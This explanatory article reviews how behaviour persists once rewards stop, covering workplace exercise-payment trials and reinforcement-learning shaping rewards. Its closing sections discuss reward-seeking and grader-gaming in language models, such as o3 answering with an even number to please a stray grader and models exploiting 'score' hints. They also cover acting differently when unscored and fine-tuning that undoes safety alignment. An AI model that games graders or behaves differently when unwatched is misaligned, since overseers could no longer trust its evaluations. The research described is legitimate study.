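Some people also lose their stake by accepting the offer, as roughly 16 of the 43 did. Some probably sign because they overestimate themselves. Employees who put their chance of reaching their exercise target in the coming month at 50% or more were about 10 percentage points more likely to sign, but none of the equally confident controls reached theirs. The experiment took place at a single company, and the combination of a paid month and a contract still needs to be tested elsewhere.

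### Paying only for visits at a planned time

If habits are responses to cues, a program should do better by paying people to exercise at the same time each day. *Creating Exercise Habits Using Incentives* (Beshears, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that shows how strong a cue can be. People who often ate popcorn at the movies ate as much stale popcorn as fresh when they sat in a movie theater, but people with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn in a meeting room.

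There is less evidence that a fixed time helps people exercise. In one survey of regular gym-goers, 75% said they tended to exercise at the same time of day, but those people did not go more often than the others. Earlier experiments that encouraged routines had promising results, but each had about 100 participants or fewer, and most also included something else, such as general lifestyle advice.

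Beshears and colleagues ran a much larger test with 2,508 Google employees who wanted to exercise more. Everyone, including the controls, chose a convenient two-hour window and got a reminder when it began each weekday. For four weeks, one group earned $3 and another $7 for each day they exercised at a company gym for at least 30 minutes, at any time of day. Two other groups could earn the same amounts, but only if they arrived within their window.

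While the payments ran, free timing led to 0.19 more visits a week than the fixed window. In the four weeks afterwards, it led to 0.10 more visits a week, a marginally significant difference, and employees with free timing were 6 percentage points more likely to go at least once in a given week.

The employees with free timing had exercised more during the program, and any kind of habit would leave them ahead, so this result alone doesn't show that free timing builds stronger habits. Beshears and colleagues therefore compared the group that earned $7 for visits within the window with the group that earned $3 for visits at any time. The two groups made about the same number of visits while paid, but more of the $7 group's visits fell within the window. Once the payments ended, the $7 group's attendance fell by 0.14 visits a week more than the $3 group's, although the cue account predicts that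 the $7 group would keep up its visits better.

One group lost $7 a visit and the other lost only $3, which weakens the comparison. People may cut back more when they lose more money, whatever the timing of their visits. But Goswami's online workers were more willing to do math after a large bonus than after a small one, so it isn't obvious which way the difference in payment would bias the result.

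Beshears and colleagues suggest that fixed windows discouraged useful visits at other times. Suppose an employee chooses 8 to 10 a.m. and one day has a meeting then. Going at 5 p.m. would be paid under free timing but not under a fixed window, so an employee with a fixed window may skip the day and never find out that 5 p.m. works well. In their model, a fixed window does better when someone would mostly exercise at that time anyway, and free timing does better when other times are just as convenient. A retired person with the same schedule every day might therefore benefit from a fixed window, even if a software engineer doesn't.

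Four weeks may also be too short for people to form a habit around a cue, judging by Lally and colleagues' study. The Google result is good evidence against paying people to keep a strict routine for a month in a busy workplace, but weaker evidence about a routine kept for half a year. The result comes from one company, and nobody seems to have repeated the matched comparison.

### Unpredictable payments and growing gaps

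A rat that got food for only some of its lever presses usually keeps pressing longer after the food stops than a rat that got food for every press. Psychologists call this the partial-reinforcement extinction effect.

One explanation is that the rat takes longer to notice that the food has stopped. If every press used to bring food, a few presses without any are a clear sign of the change. If each press had a one-in-five chance of bringing food, ten presses in a row without any would be fairly ordinary, with a probability of about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Another explanation is that the rat has learned to keep pressing through stretches without food.

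The first explanation is unlikely to apply to people who know the date of their last payment, but the second might. Someone who is paid for only some visits gets used to unpaid visits while the program is still running. If the gaps between payments also grow, the end of the program feels like another gap.

Behavior that lasts longer is not necessarily a habit, however. In the experiments Bouton reviewed, rats formed a habit when every tone came with food but not when only about half did.

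Arad, Gneezy and Mograbi (2023), in *Intermittent incentives to encourage exercising in the long run*, tested intermittent payment schedules at a gym, including unpredictable payments and payments at widening intervals. After the payments ended, only the groups with intermittent schedules went to the gym more than the controls.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that intermittent payment is better than steady payment. Suppose intermittent payment leaves people 0.30 visits a week above the controls and steady payment leaves them 0.20 above, each with a margin of error of 0.25. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the 0.10 difference between the schedules could easily be chance. The two schedules have to be compared directly. The closest thing to a second test, which used an on-and-off schedule at a large company, included that comparison.

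### More money at the start, or money every other week

That test was part of a larger experiment with 980 employees of a Fortune 500 company, reported in *The Structure of Health Incentives* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2020). The experiment compared four ways of paying for up to two gym visits a week.

| Schedule | Payment per visit | Paid weeks | Maximum earnings | Who got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
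| Constant | $10 | 8 | $160 | Members and non-members |
| Front-loaded | $25 for two weeks, then $5 | 8 | $160 | Members and non-members |
| Short | $10 | 4 | $80 | Non-members |
| On and off | $10 | 8 of 16, chosen at random | $160 | Members |

The argument for front-loading comes from a model of people who keep putting off joining a gym because they wrongly believe they will do it tomorrow. Such a person joins today only if

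βb − c + p > (1 − β)f

Here b is the later benefit of a visit, c is the effort it takes today, p is today's payment and f is the one-time trouble of joining. β (beta) is the weight the person gives to anything in the future. The right-hand side is what they seem to gain by putting off joining until tomorrow.

With the earlier numbers, now in dollars (β = 0.6, b = 8 and c = 6), βb − c is −1.2. If joining is as bad as losing $20, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so any payment above $9.20 gets the person to join. A payment of $10 is enough, and $25 has no additional effect. If joining is as bad as losing $50, the payment has to exceed $21.20, so only the front-loaded schedule gets the person to join. Later payments don't affect this decision, because a person who puts off joining today expects to join tomorrow and collect them anyway.

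Few employees seem to have needed the higher payment. Both schedules raised the share of non-members who joined by 10 percentage points. Among existing members, the front-loaded group went only slightly more often than the constant group in the two $25 weeks and clearly less often in the six $5 weeks.

In the eight weeks after the payments ended, the constant group kept about half of its gain, while the front-loaded group showed no increase over the controls. A fading habit would produce roughly this pattern, since the front-loaded group did most of its extra exercise at the beginning. In the earlier example of a habit stock, extra visits fell by 18% a week. At that rate, only about 30% of the habit from the first two weeks would be left six weeks later. The constant group's gain faded too, and within a few months its attendance was close to the controls'.

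The four-week schedule helps show whether a longer program is worth its cost. It got less than half as many non-members to join as the eight-week schedules did, but the share still exercising after the payments stopped was only slightly smaller. The extra four weeks seem to have attracted mostly people who joined for the money and quit when the payments ended.

There is little other evidence on these schedules. *The impact of financial incentives on physical activity for employees*, a review of workplace programs, found only six suitable studies, two of them about gym visits. It reports that paying $10 a visit for eight weeks still had an effect at follow-up. Compared with controls, the share going at least once a week was 9.3 percentage points higher among gym members and 3.6 points higher among non-members.

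In *Effect of Different Financial Incentive Structures on Promoting Physical Activity Among Adults*, constant payments also got people to walk more than payments that rose or fell over two weeks, for about the same total. Each dollar bought 582 extra steps with constant payments and 153 with falling ones. The advantage lasted for one week after the payments stopped and was gone by the second or third. Constant payments worked better than front-loaded ones in both this trial and the gym trial while the payments ran, but the difference lasted as long as two months only in the gym trial.

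The on-and-off schedule was meant to let the habit built in paid weeks sustain visits in unpaid weeks. But in the habit-stock example, each paid week adds 1 visit directly and about 0.67 later, so eight paid weeks add about 13 visits whether they come in a row or are spread out. Spreading them out helps only if there are diminishing returns, for example because habit can't add visits for someone who already goes as often as they can.

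Over the 16 weeks, the on-and-off schedule's average effect was 60% to 100% of the effect constant payment had during its paid weeks, depending on the measure. Without any carry-over, it should have been 50%, since the employees could earn money in only half of the weeks. Over 24 weeks, the on-and-off group averaged slightly more visits than the constant group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results are evidence of a short-lived habit, but they don't show whether it makes intermittent payment better value.

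A program can also shrink payments instead of stopping or alternating them. *Reduction of Financial Health Incentives and Changes in Physical Activity* examined a walking app that cut its rewards by about 90% after users had earned them for more than a year. Over the next eight weeks, users walked about 100 to 300 fewer steps a day. Earlier research had estimated that the app added about 900 steps a day in its first year, or 1,800 among inactive people, so users seem to have kept most of the gain. But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to keep the full rewards, and eight weeks is a short time. Users also still had the app and a small payment, either of which may have kept them walking.

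### Paying only for a good week

An impatient person minds tomorrow's effort less than today's. Aggarwal, Dizon-Ross and Zucker (2024), in *Designing Incentives for Impatient People*, use this to get more effort for the same money. Suppose someone needs $10 to work today, but would agree today to work tomorrow for $5. Paying for each day separately takes $10 a day, or $20 for two days. But if they are paid only for completing both days, $15 is enough, because on the first day they want $10 for that day's work and $5 for the next day's.

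The worker also has a reason to finish, because by the second day the first day's effort is already spent and $10 of effort earns the whole $15. The method works even for people who don't realize how impatient they are, whereas a commitment contract appeals mainly to people who expect to need it.

The researchers tested this with 3,192 adults in Tamil Nadu, India, who had diabetes or were at high risk of it. For 12 weeks, most could earn phone credit by walking 10,000 steps a day. The standard payment was 20 rupees (about $0.33) for each successful day. A large group earned this only in weeks when they reached the target on at least four days (five for some). A monitoring group wore step counters without payment and reached the target on 29% of days. The table shows how much each contract increased that share, as reported in the 2022 version by Aggarwal and colleagues.

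| Contract | People | Added percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rupees a day, paid weekly | 902 | 20.7 |
| The same, only after four or five good days | 1,106 | 19.4 |
| 20 rupees, paid daily | 166 | 19.9 |
| 20 rupees, paid every four weeks | 164 | 17.9 |
| 10 rupees, paid weekly | 66 | 12.8 |

The contracts with a weekly minimum got people to walk about as much for less money, because they paid nothing for successful days in weeks that fell short of the minimum. People with the five-day minimum were paid for only 85% of their successful days. More frequent payment made no clear difference, so these participants seem to have been impatient about effort but not about money.

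Compared with the standard contract, a weekly minimum raised the share of successful days by about 3 percentage points among the more impatient half of participants and lowered it by about 3 points among the rest. The researchers measured impatience with statements such as "I'm always saying: I'll do it tomorrow". The difference between the halves matches the theory's prediction but is only marginally significant.

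The researchers gave step counters to the last 1,254 people to enroll, including controls, for another 12 weeks without payment for walking. A later appendix by Aggarwal and colleagues gives results for 1,122 of them. The people who had earned incentives walked 537 more steps a day than the others, with a margin of error of about 430, and reached the target on 7.1 percentage points more days. During the program, incentives had added 1,286 steps and 19.6 points, so about 42% of the gain in steps and 36% of the gain in days on target remained. The effect was still visible at the end of the 12 weeks.

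The researchers' estimates of how much of the effect persisted range from about 40% in the 2022 version to about 60% in one part of the 2024 version. The 60% figure is a ratio of percentage increases instead of extra steps. People without incentives recorded fewer steps after the program, partly because they wore their step counters less, so the same number of extra steps was a larger percentage increase.

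These results combine all the contracts, so they show that paying for steps had a lasting effect, but not whether a weekly minimum made it last longer. People who were more impatient kept about as much of their gain as others did. A second study in the same setting tested personal step targets but not weekly minimums, so the test of weekly minimums has not been repeated either.

The existing data could hardly settle the question. If the 1,122 people were spread across the contracts in the same proportions as in the whole trial, a comparison of the standard contract with the weekly minimum would have a margin of error of about 470 steps a day, nearly as large as the entire remaining effect. Reducing the margin to 150 steps would take about ten times as many people.

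## What happens to a trained AI behavior when its reward is removed

AI developers also use rewards that they later take away. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after some of them, and adjusts to make actions followed by more reward more likely. The trained system's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers sometimes add a shaping reward, an extra reward during training for behavior that the main reward does not directly encourage. A shaping reward that ends is the closest AI counterpart to a temporary gym payment.

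### Why a system may need a bonus to invest

Investment behaviors, such as exploring, gathering information or checking an answer, require a sacrifice now and bring a benefit later. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. A reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its value, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses.

Suppose looking up a fact carries a penalty of 1 and leads to a reward of 3 twenty steps later. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the later reward is worth about 2.5 at the time of the lookup, so training favors the lookup. If γ is 0.9, it is worth only about 0.36, so training favors skipping it. Unlike a person with present bias, a system that discounts this way doesn't plan to look things up later. A shaping reward of 1 for each lookup would cancel the penalty, so training would favor the lookup even when γ is 0.9.

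A system may also need a bonus for effort that the main reward already justifies, because it can't learn from that reward until it has come across it. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained six types of network to follow an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sent the agent back, so it had to find the path by trial and error and remember it. When only success was rewarded, the six types succeeded in 6% to 20% of attempts. When each false step also carried a penalty of 1/128 of the success reward, all six ended at 0%, although the best possible policy had not changed. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar places raised one network with a good memory from 0% to 55%, while a network with no memory stayed at 0%.

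Developers of language models also use shaping rewards for response length, format, style and readability. The 2026 survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* lists these uses and warns that every added reward gives the model something new to exploit.

### Fixed weights and continued training

If training has stopped, the weights are fixed and removing the reward changes nothing. Reward affects a policy only through training, so a model that learned to check its answers will go on checking them in the same situations, however long it goes unrewarded. A rat presses less once the food stops because it is still learning, which a model with fixed weights is not. As Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal note in *RL's Razor* (2025), today's models are largely static once deployed. Their retained share is 100% for a reason that has no parallel in people, who can't stop learning. (A model may still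 act differently if it infers that nobody is scoring it, which the next section covers.)

After the bonus is removed, the behavior still has some drawback, such as taking time, using computing power or incurring a small penalty. If training continues, it gradually shifts the policy toward an alternative with less of a drawback, unless the remaining reward outweighs it.

Trained behavior erodes because something counts against it, not simply because the reward is gone. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained six language models on their own answers while treating every answer as equally good. Average mathematics scores rose in all six, including from 49.0 to 52.0 in the largest Qwen model. The paper reports each model's best average score, which may overstate the method's benefit, but the models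 clearly did not lose their abilities just because they went unrewarded.

### How long unlearning takes

A simple example gives the speed. A policy invests with probability p, investing costs c, and once the bonus has gone it brings no reward at all. The policy stores its tendency to invest as the log-odds θ = ln(p/(1 − p)). Policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, moves θ in the direction that raises the expected reward, which here is −cp. On average, θ then changes like this:

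rate of change of θ = −ηc·p(1 − p)

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the policy almost always invests, because it then rarely tries skipping and gets little evidence that skipping is cheaper. Since 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + e^θ + e^−θ, adding up the time over the whole decline gives

time until p = 0.5: (2θ + e^θ − e^−θ)/(ηc)

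where θ is now the log-odds at the moment the bonus ends.

| Probability of investing when the bonus ends | Time until it falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.3/(ηc) |
| 0.99 | 108.2/(ηc) |
| 0.999 | 1,012.8/(ηc) |

If η and c are both 0.1, the first two times are about 1,330 and 10,820 training updates. A stronger initial tendency therefore lasts much longer, but it still declines.

The probability of the behavior also falls slowly at first and then comparatively quickly. About 88% of the time it takes to drop from 0.99 to 0.5 passes before it reaches 0.9. A developer who tested the system soon after removing the bonus could therefore find the behavior almost intact and wrongly conclude that it was permanent. Gym attendance, by contrast, usually falls most in the first weeks after payment ends.

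Suppose investing does bring some later reward, worth b after discounting, so that it reduces total reward by only c − b. If b offsets 80% of c, unlearning takes five times as long, and if b exceeds c, the behavior becomes more common even without a bonus. In that case, the temporary bonus works like paying someone to get through the trouble of joining a gym.

Under some training methods, a behavior with a small penalty can fade as fast as one with a large penalty. The method Xiong and colleagues use for rewarded training compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. In the example, if the group of answers is large, this cancels out the penalty c. The time becomes 2(e^(θ/2) − e^(−θ/2))/η whatever the size of the penalty, which is 5.3/η from a starting probability of 0.9 and 19.7/η from 0.99. This holds only if the answers'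 rewards don't differ for any other reason. When some answers are right and others wrong, that difference usually dominates and a small penalty matters less.

Developers often fade a bonus out instead of stopping it abruptly. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) describes a bonus for correct answers that resemble expert-guided ones, which shrinks evenly to zero over training so that the model does not rely on it. In the example, fading doesn't help by itself. A bonus that starts at 2c and shrinks evenly to zero averages c, so the policy ends where it began. A constant bonus of 2c that stopped halfway through the same period would have the same result, because only the total bonus and the total cost matter. Fading can help if the model gets better at the behavior during the extra time, so that its cost falls or its reward rises.

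A temporary bonus can have lasting effects on behavior in a real system. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) gave game-playing agents a bonus for actions that were common in their own best games, and gradually reduced it to zero. They point out that removing the bonus does not undo the updates it has already caused. By then, an agent may have found a strategy it would never have found otherwise, and the game's own score can continue to reinforce that strategy.

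### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Some bonuses are safe to remove because they never change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a shaping reward has this property if it takes the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before an action, s′ is the situation after it, and Φ (phi) is a potential, a number the developer assigns to each situation. The system receives a bonus for moving to a situation with a higher potential and a penalty for moving back.

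Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1), and having a map has a potential of 2 while everything else has a potential of 0. The agent gains 2 by picking up the map and loses 2 by dropping it. If it still has the map at the end, it loses the 2 on the final step. Every route through the task earns the same total bonus, so the bonus can't make one route better than another. With discounting, the total is −Φ(start) whatever the agent does, as long as the end has a potential of 0.

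A flat bonus of 2 for each time the agent picked up the map would instead reward it for dropping the map and picking it up again. To prevent this, the bonus must add up to zero over any cycle, according to Brown University's teaching slides (2024). In practice, one agent rewarded for progress toward a goal on a bicycle learned to ride in a loop.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary. Unless the developer knows more about the task, any other change except rescaling the whole reward may make a worse policy score highest.

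This theorem implies that if a potential-based bonus helped a system find the best policy, continued training without the bonus should not move the system away from that policy. It also implies that the bonus can't make an action with a delayed benefit the best choice if the main reward does not. In the lookup example with γ = 0.9, skipping the lookup would remain the best choice under any potential-based bonus that uses the same γ. To get lookups, the developer would have to raise γ or add a bonus that does change the best policy, and continued training would undo the effect of such a bonus once it ended.

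The guarantee covers the best policy but not how the system behaves while it trains without the bonus. Many systems store Q-values, which are estimates of the total reward that will follow each action. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a potential-based bonus causes the same updates as starting the system with different Q-values. When the bonus ends, the estimates for each situation are therefore too low by that situation's potential. The ranking of actions within a situation is still right at first, but as training corrects the estimates one by one, actions that lead to high-potential situations can look worse than they are for a while. Adding the potential back to the stored estimates when the bonus ends would avoid this temporary error.

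Many bonuses used in practice aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Malegaonkar and colleagues note that neither of their exploration bonuses is potential-based, and Pham and colleagues report the same of theirs. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robotics projects have relied on simpler bonuses that can change the best policy.

### An agent with its own copy of the reward

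In the AI experiment closest to the payment studies, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (*Value Internalization*, 2024) trained an agent to reach a green square on a 5-by-5 grid with three randomly placed obstacles. The agent could turn on the spot without penalty, but each forward move subtracted 0.045 from its reward. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for reaching the square, about nine times the penalty for a forward move, and the grid then changed. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

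After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, but training continued. The agent's performance rapidly fell to zero, while an agent that kept its caregiver went on improving until it was close to the best possible. Ten repetitions gave qualitatively the same result. The agent had learned the best policy for the reward that remained, which was to turn on the spot, because moving forward still carried a penalty of 0.045 and no longer brought any reward.

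Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another agent a second neural network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the agent's situation and action. When the caregiver left, this network's predictions replaced the missing rewards. The agent kept reaching the square as often as one that still had a caregiver.

The internal copy of the reward also supported new learning. The researchers trained agents in grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five obstacles and no caregiver. Agents that kept learning from the internal copy did significantly better than agents with fixed weights, which had kept only part of their ability in the harder grids. The agents using the internal copy did about as well as agents that learned from the true reward.

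With only a twelfth of the usual training data, the second network was a poor copy. After the caregiver left, the agent earned more and more internal reward but reached the square less often, because it had learned to move in loops that the network scored highly. Each doubling of the number of rewards cut the network's prediction error about tenfold.

In a two-player version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when the other player reached the goal, which that player could do only if the agent moved a boulder out of the way. After the caregiver left, the agent stopped helping unless it had an internal copy of the reward.

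Rong and Kleiman-Weiner offer this as a model of how children take on their caregivers' values. It is more limited as evidence about temporary rewards, because the agent with the copy was never without a reward. The researchers designed its internal reward to start when the caregiver's reward stopped. The experiment therefore shows that a behavior can continue after the caregiver stops rewarding it, but not that it can continue without any reward.

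Developers of language models have human raters compare a model's answers, train a second network to predict the ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. The model doesn't unlearn anything when the raters stop, but further training on the predictions will amplify any mistakes in them.

### How earlier experience slows reversal

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, studied an agent that chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. At first, its environment always rewards following the rule. The agent then moves to a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only completing the task. This is harsher than removing a bonus, but similar in effect to removing one from a behavior that takes time or effort.

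The agent in their mathematical model keeps a count of what the environment has rewarded. After h exposures that rewarded the rule and n that rewarded the task, it breaks the rule with probability

(1 + n)/(2 + h + n)

This reaches one half when n equals h, so undoing the earlier learning takes as many exposures as the learning did, but the first violation comes much sooner. The table is based on the assumption that someone checks one decision at each exposure.

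| Earlier exposures that rewarded the rule | Exposures until the agent breaks the rule at least half the time | Exposures until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Any number, with a short memory | At most 7 | At most 5 |

The last row describes an agent that moves 10% of the way toward each new outcome and so gradually forgets the old ones. Extra early training does little to keep it from breaking the rule. Even when the agent has a full memory, one of its copies will break the rule early if many run at once. With 100 copies and 1,000 earlier exposures, the first violation would probably come within about 4 exposures instead of 37.

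In both the counting model and the policy-gradient example, a stronger tendency takes longer to reverse, but the decline follows a different course. In the counting model, an agent that starts out following the rule 99% of the time has had 98 earlier exposures. Its probability of following the rule falls to 90% after 10 new exposures and to 50% after 98, so the decline shows up early. In the policy-gradient example, most of the decline time passes before the probability reaches 90%. An early test is therefore more informative for some ways of learning than for others.

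Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks, giving them about 139 exposures to each situation before the sandbox. One network learned to predict which action the environment would reward and kept retraining on its whole history, a technique called replay. After 21 sandbox exposures per situation, it broke the rule 12% of the time in situations where the earlier environment had never rewarded doing so. Similar networks that trained only on the newest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 exposures. A policy-gradient network without replay always broke the rule after 10 exposures, while one with replay never did.

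Replay protects the old behavior by keeping the old rewards in the training data, so part of the original reward continues, as it does with Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's internal copy. Brennan and colleagues used tiny networks and say their experiments don't establish that deployed language models work the same way. They propose testing this on a language model.

### Taking away hints and helpers

Developers also withdraw other kinds of training aid, and several papers from 2026 measured how well the trained behavior held up afterwards. In *Action Shaping*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to control simulated bodies, with a helper adjusting each network's actions, and removed the helper after training. On 20 tasks, removing a simple helper barely reduced performance. The main network had learned to do the helper's part, and the helper's influence had faded during training although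 no one had scheduled it to.

Removing the helper worked only if the main network could still learn and could reproduce the helper's adjustment exactly by changing the weights of its output layer. Removing a more complex helper, which the output layer could only approximate, lowered performance by 0.44 to 0.78 on a scale standardized for each task. Developers can estimate this loss beforehand from the size of the helper's adjustments during training.

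Language models are often given written hints, or "skills", on how to approach a task. *SkillScaffold* (2026) took training tasks on which such hints had helped a model early on, and later tested the model on them without hints. Its success rate rose by 16.6 to 65.0 percentage points on four benchmarks, though the gain on one of them could be due to chance. The study compared earlier and later versions of the same model, so some of the improvement may have come from ordinary practice. The researchers also chose tasks on which the model had needed help, so its scores were likely to rise anyway.

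*PATS* (2026) found that a small model absorbed only part of its hints. The model was more likely to produce certain successful responses with hints than without them. After 50 training steps, this gap had shrunk by 38%, and restoring the hints still improved the model's performance.

The training method makes a large difference. *SkillCore* (2026) compared training on the same successful examples with the hints left in and with them removed. The table shows how often each model still tried to call on a skill when tested without any skills.

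| Model | Before this training | Trained with hints removed | Trained with hints left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 16.7% | 2.6% | 44.5% |
| 72 billion weights | 33.6% | 0.9% | 59.5% |

Because both versions learned from the same examples for the same number of rounds, this is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. Practice with an aid can make a model more dependent on it, and practice without the aid can remove most of that dependence. But these experiments concern help with a task, not rewards. A model that no longer needs hints has become more capable, but a model that learned to check its work for a reward may stop when the reward is removed, even if it is still able to check.

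### Forgetting in language models

Developers first train language models to predict enormous amounts of text (pre-training), then train them further on much smaller datasets. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this difference in size makes the second stage easy to undo.

Researchers trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, either writing positive film reviews or giving safe answers. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The desired behavior declined quickly at first and then more slowly. Models with more training in the desired behavior declined faster and ended up worse. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

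Another test compared moving a model from an earlier stage of further training to a later one with moving it back. Moving it back produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although the difference was sometimes negligible (0.1719 versus 0.1721).

These results seem to contradict those of Brennan and colleagues, whose agent was harder to reverse the more experience it had. The type of training probably explains part of the difference. Ji and colleagues used supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate examples instead of finding out which of its own actions earn more. For the investing policy, imitating examples of *not* investing changes θ at a rate of −ηp, which is fastest when the policy is most likely to invest. The time until p reaches 0.5 is (θ + 1 − e^−θ)/η, which is 3.1/η from p = 0.9 and 5.6/η from p = 0.99. The stronger tendency therefore takes less than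 twice as long to reverse, compared with about eight times as long under policy-gradient training.

This explains a fast initial decline but not why the more heavily trained models ended up worse. Ji and colleagues attribute that to a tendency to return to pre-trained behavior. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that the examples furthest from a model's current predictions contribute most to this return, which fits both explanations. Ji and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion weights, all now old, and they taught the models the opposite behavior instead of just removing a reward.

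Later training is usually on a different task, and earlier abilities may survive it better. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then measured how much its scores fell on unrelated tests. Reinforcement learning left its earlier abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised training weakened them more to reach the same level on the new task.

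The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had shifted the model's output probabilities on the new task. This shift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment and 71% in language models. Reinforcement learning shifts the probabilities less than supervised training does because the model learns from answers it already tends to give. In the toy experiment, though, supervised training on answers chosen to minimize the shift caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the type of training does not by itself determine how much a model forgets.

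Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that a model might keep checking its answers after a developer removes the bonus for checking and then uses reinforcement learning on an unrelated task. However, the study measured abilities that the new training did not penalize. Checking takes time and makes answers longer, so a reward for speed or brevity would directly discourage it.

*Never Stop Thinking* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a voice assistant based on a language model with 8 billion weights. After a stage of training that favored brief responses on every type of task, the assistant became worse at questions that require several lookups in a row, where each lookup takes time and the answer comes only at the end. Li and Shi conclude that "whatever the reward omits, optimization trades away". They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that varied by type of task. Every measure of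 correctness improved, and the share of tasks completed rose from 48% to about 73%.

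## Whether an AI model behaves differently when it believes no reward is at stake

A model with fixed weights can't unlearn a behavior, but it can act differently in different situations. Suppose a developer rewards a model for double-checking its answers and then releases it. The model might go on checking for everyone, or it might check only when a task looks like an exercise that will be scored. The second case is closer to what happens when an employer stops paying for gym visits.

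Whether a model behaves differently when it believes no reward is at stake depends on what its training instilled. Training may have instilled a disposition, which is a tendency to act a certain way in certain situations whether or not anyone rewards it. It may instead have instilled reward-seeking, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's answers, such as a program that tests its code. A model's "beliefs" here are the information its actions reflect, and the word implies nothing about consciousness.

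### Two accounts of what training instills

Turner (2022) argued that trained systems generally don't aim for reward. If a model rereads its arithmetic and the right answer earns a reward, training strengthens the rereading, even if the model has no information that a reward exists.

In a well-known experiment that fits this account, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. This habit earned rewards in training, but the agent was aiming for neither the coin nor the reward.

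Training can also spread behavior that the reward doesn't depend on. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a simple policy with a reward based only on the quality of its actions. A trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and one that accompanied poor actions became rarer. The study tracked these changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If training multiplied the probability of each answer in proportion to its reward, the equation would give

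change in the trait's share = Cov(reward, trait)/average reward

Suppose a model checks 40% of its answers, and gets 80% of the checked answers right but only 60% of the others. With a reward of 1 for each right answer, the average reward is 0.68 and the covariance between checking and reward is 0.048. Dividing the covariance by the average reward gives the increase in the share of checked answers, which is about 7 percentage points, to 47%. If checking made no difference to accuracy, the share would stay the same. A model that never checked its answers couldn't start, because training would have no checked answers to strengthen.

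The same process could make thinking about the grader more common, if answers that involve such thinking score higher. The best argument for expecting reward-seeking is that it works in every graded task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and the model doesn't need to reason about what the reward is good for. Reward-seeking is also hard to train away. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to the study by Højmark and colleagues, points out that developers can't reward a model for not trying to get a high reward.

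Some models respond to signs of grading. In one test that Højmark and colleagues describe, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training answered 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* found that, as training went on, a model increasingly exploited hints labeled "score" or "grade" but not hints labeled "cost" or "loss". A habit of following any stray hint wouldn't produce that difference.

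The two accounts predict different behavior from a model that developers rewarded for checking or exploring.

| What the model believes | Disposition | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards checking | Checks | Checks |
| The grader rewards only speed | Checks | Skips the check |
| Nobody is grading | Checks if the task resembles training | May skip the check |
| The task is new, but a grader would want checking | May not check | Checks |

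The last row favors reward-seeking, since a model that works out what a grader would want can do the same on unfamiliar tasks. The third row is less definite. A reward-seeking model has no grader to please in ungraded use, so its training is little help in predicting what it will do. But it might keep checking because it treats the user as a kind of grader or assumes that someone is monitoring it.

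A model can have habits that reward trained into it and also pursue reward flexibly. In *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes*, nostalgebraist (2026) calls the habits "reward-instilled reflexes" and argues that they include many of the annoying habits of current models. For example, a model may agree that a user dislikes a report that oversells its results, and then write another one. This resembles an animal that carries on in an outcome-devaluation test, because the habit continues after its apparent purpose has gone. A reader who studies reward-seeking replied that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants, and nostalgebraist agreed that this happens too.

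Another reader asked two models to research a topic extensively before building a program, and then to improve the program in stages. OpenAI's Sol built the program first, made a few searches afterwards and stopped after 30 minutes, while Anthropic's Opus 5 worked for 90 minutes. The reader suspected that Sol's training had rewarded only results that software could verify. That is possible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and Sol might have skipped the initial research in a graded task too.

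### Teaching a model what its grader wants

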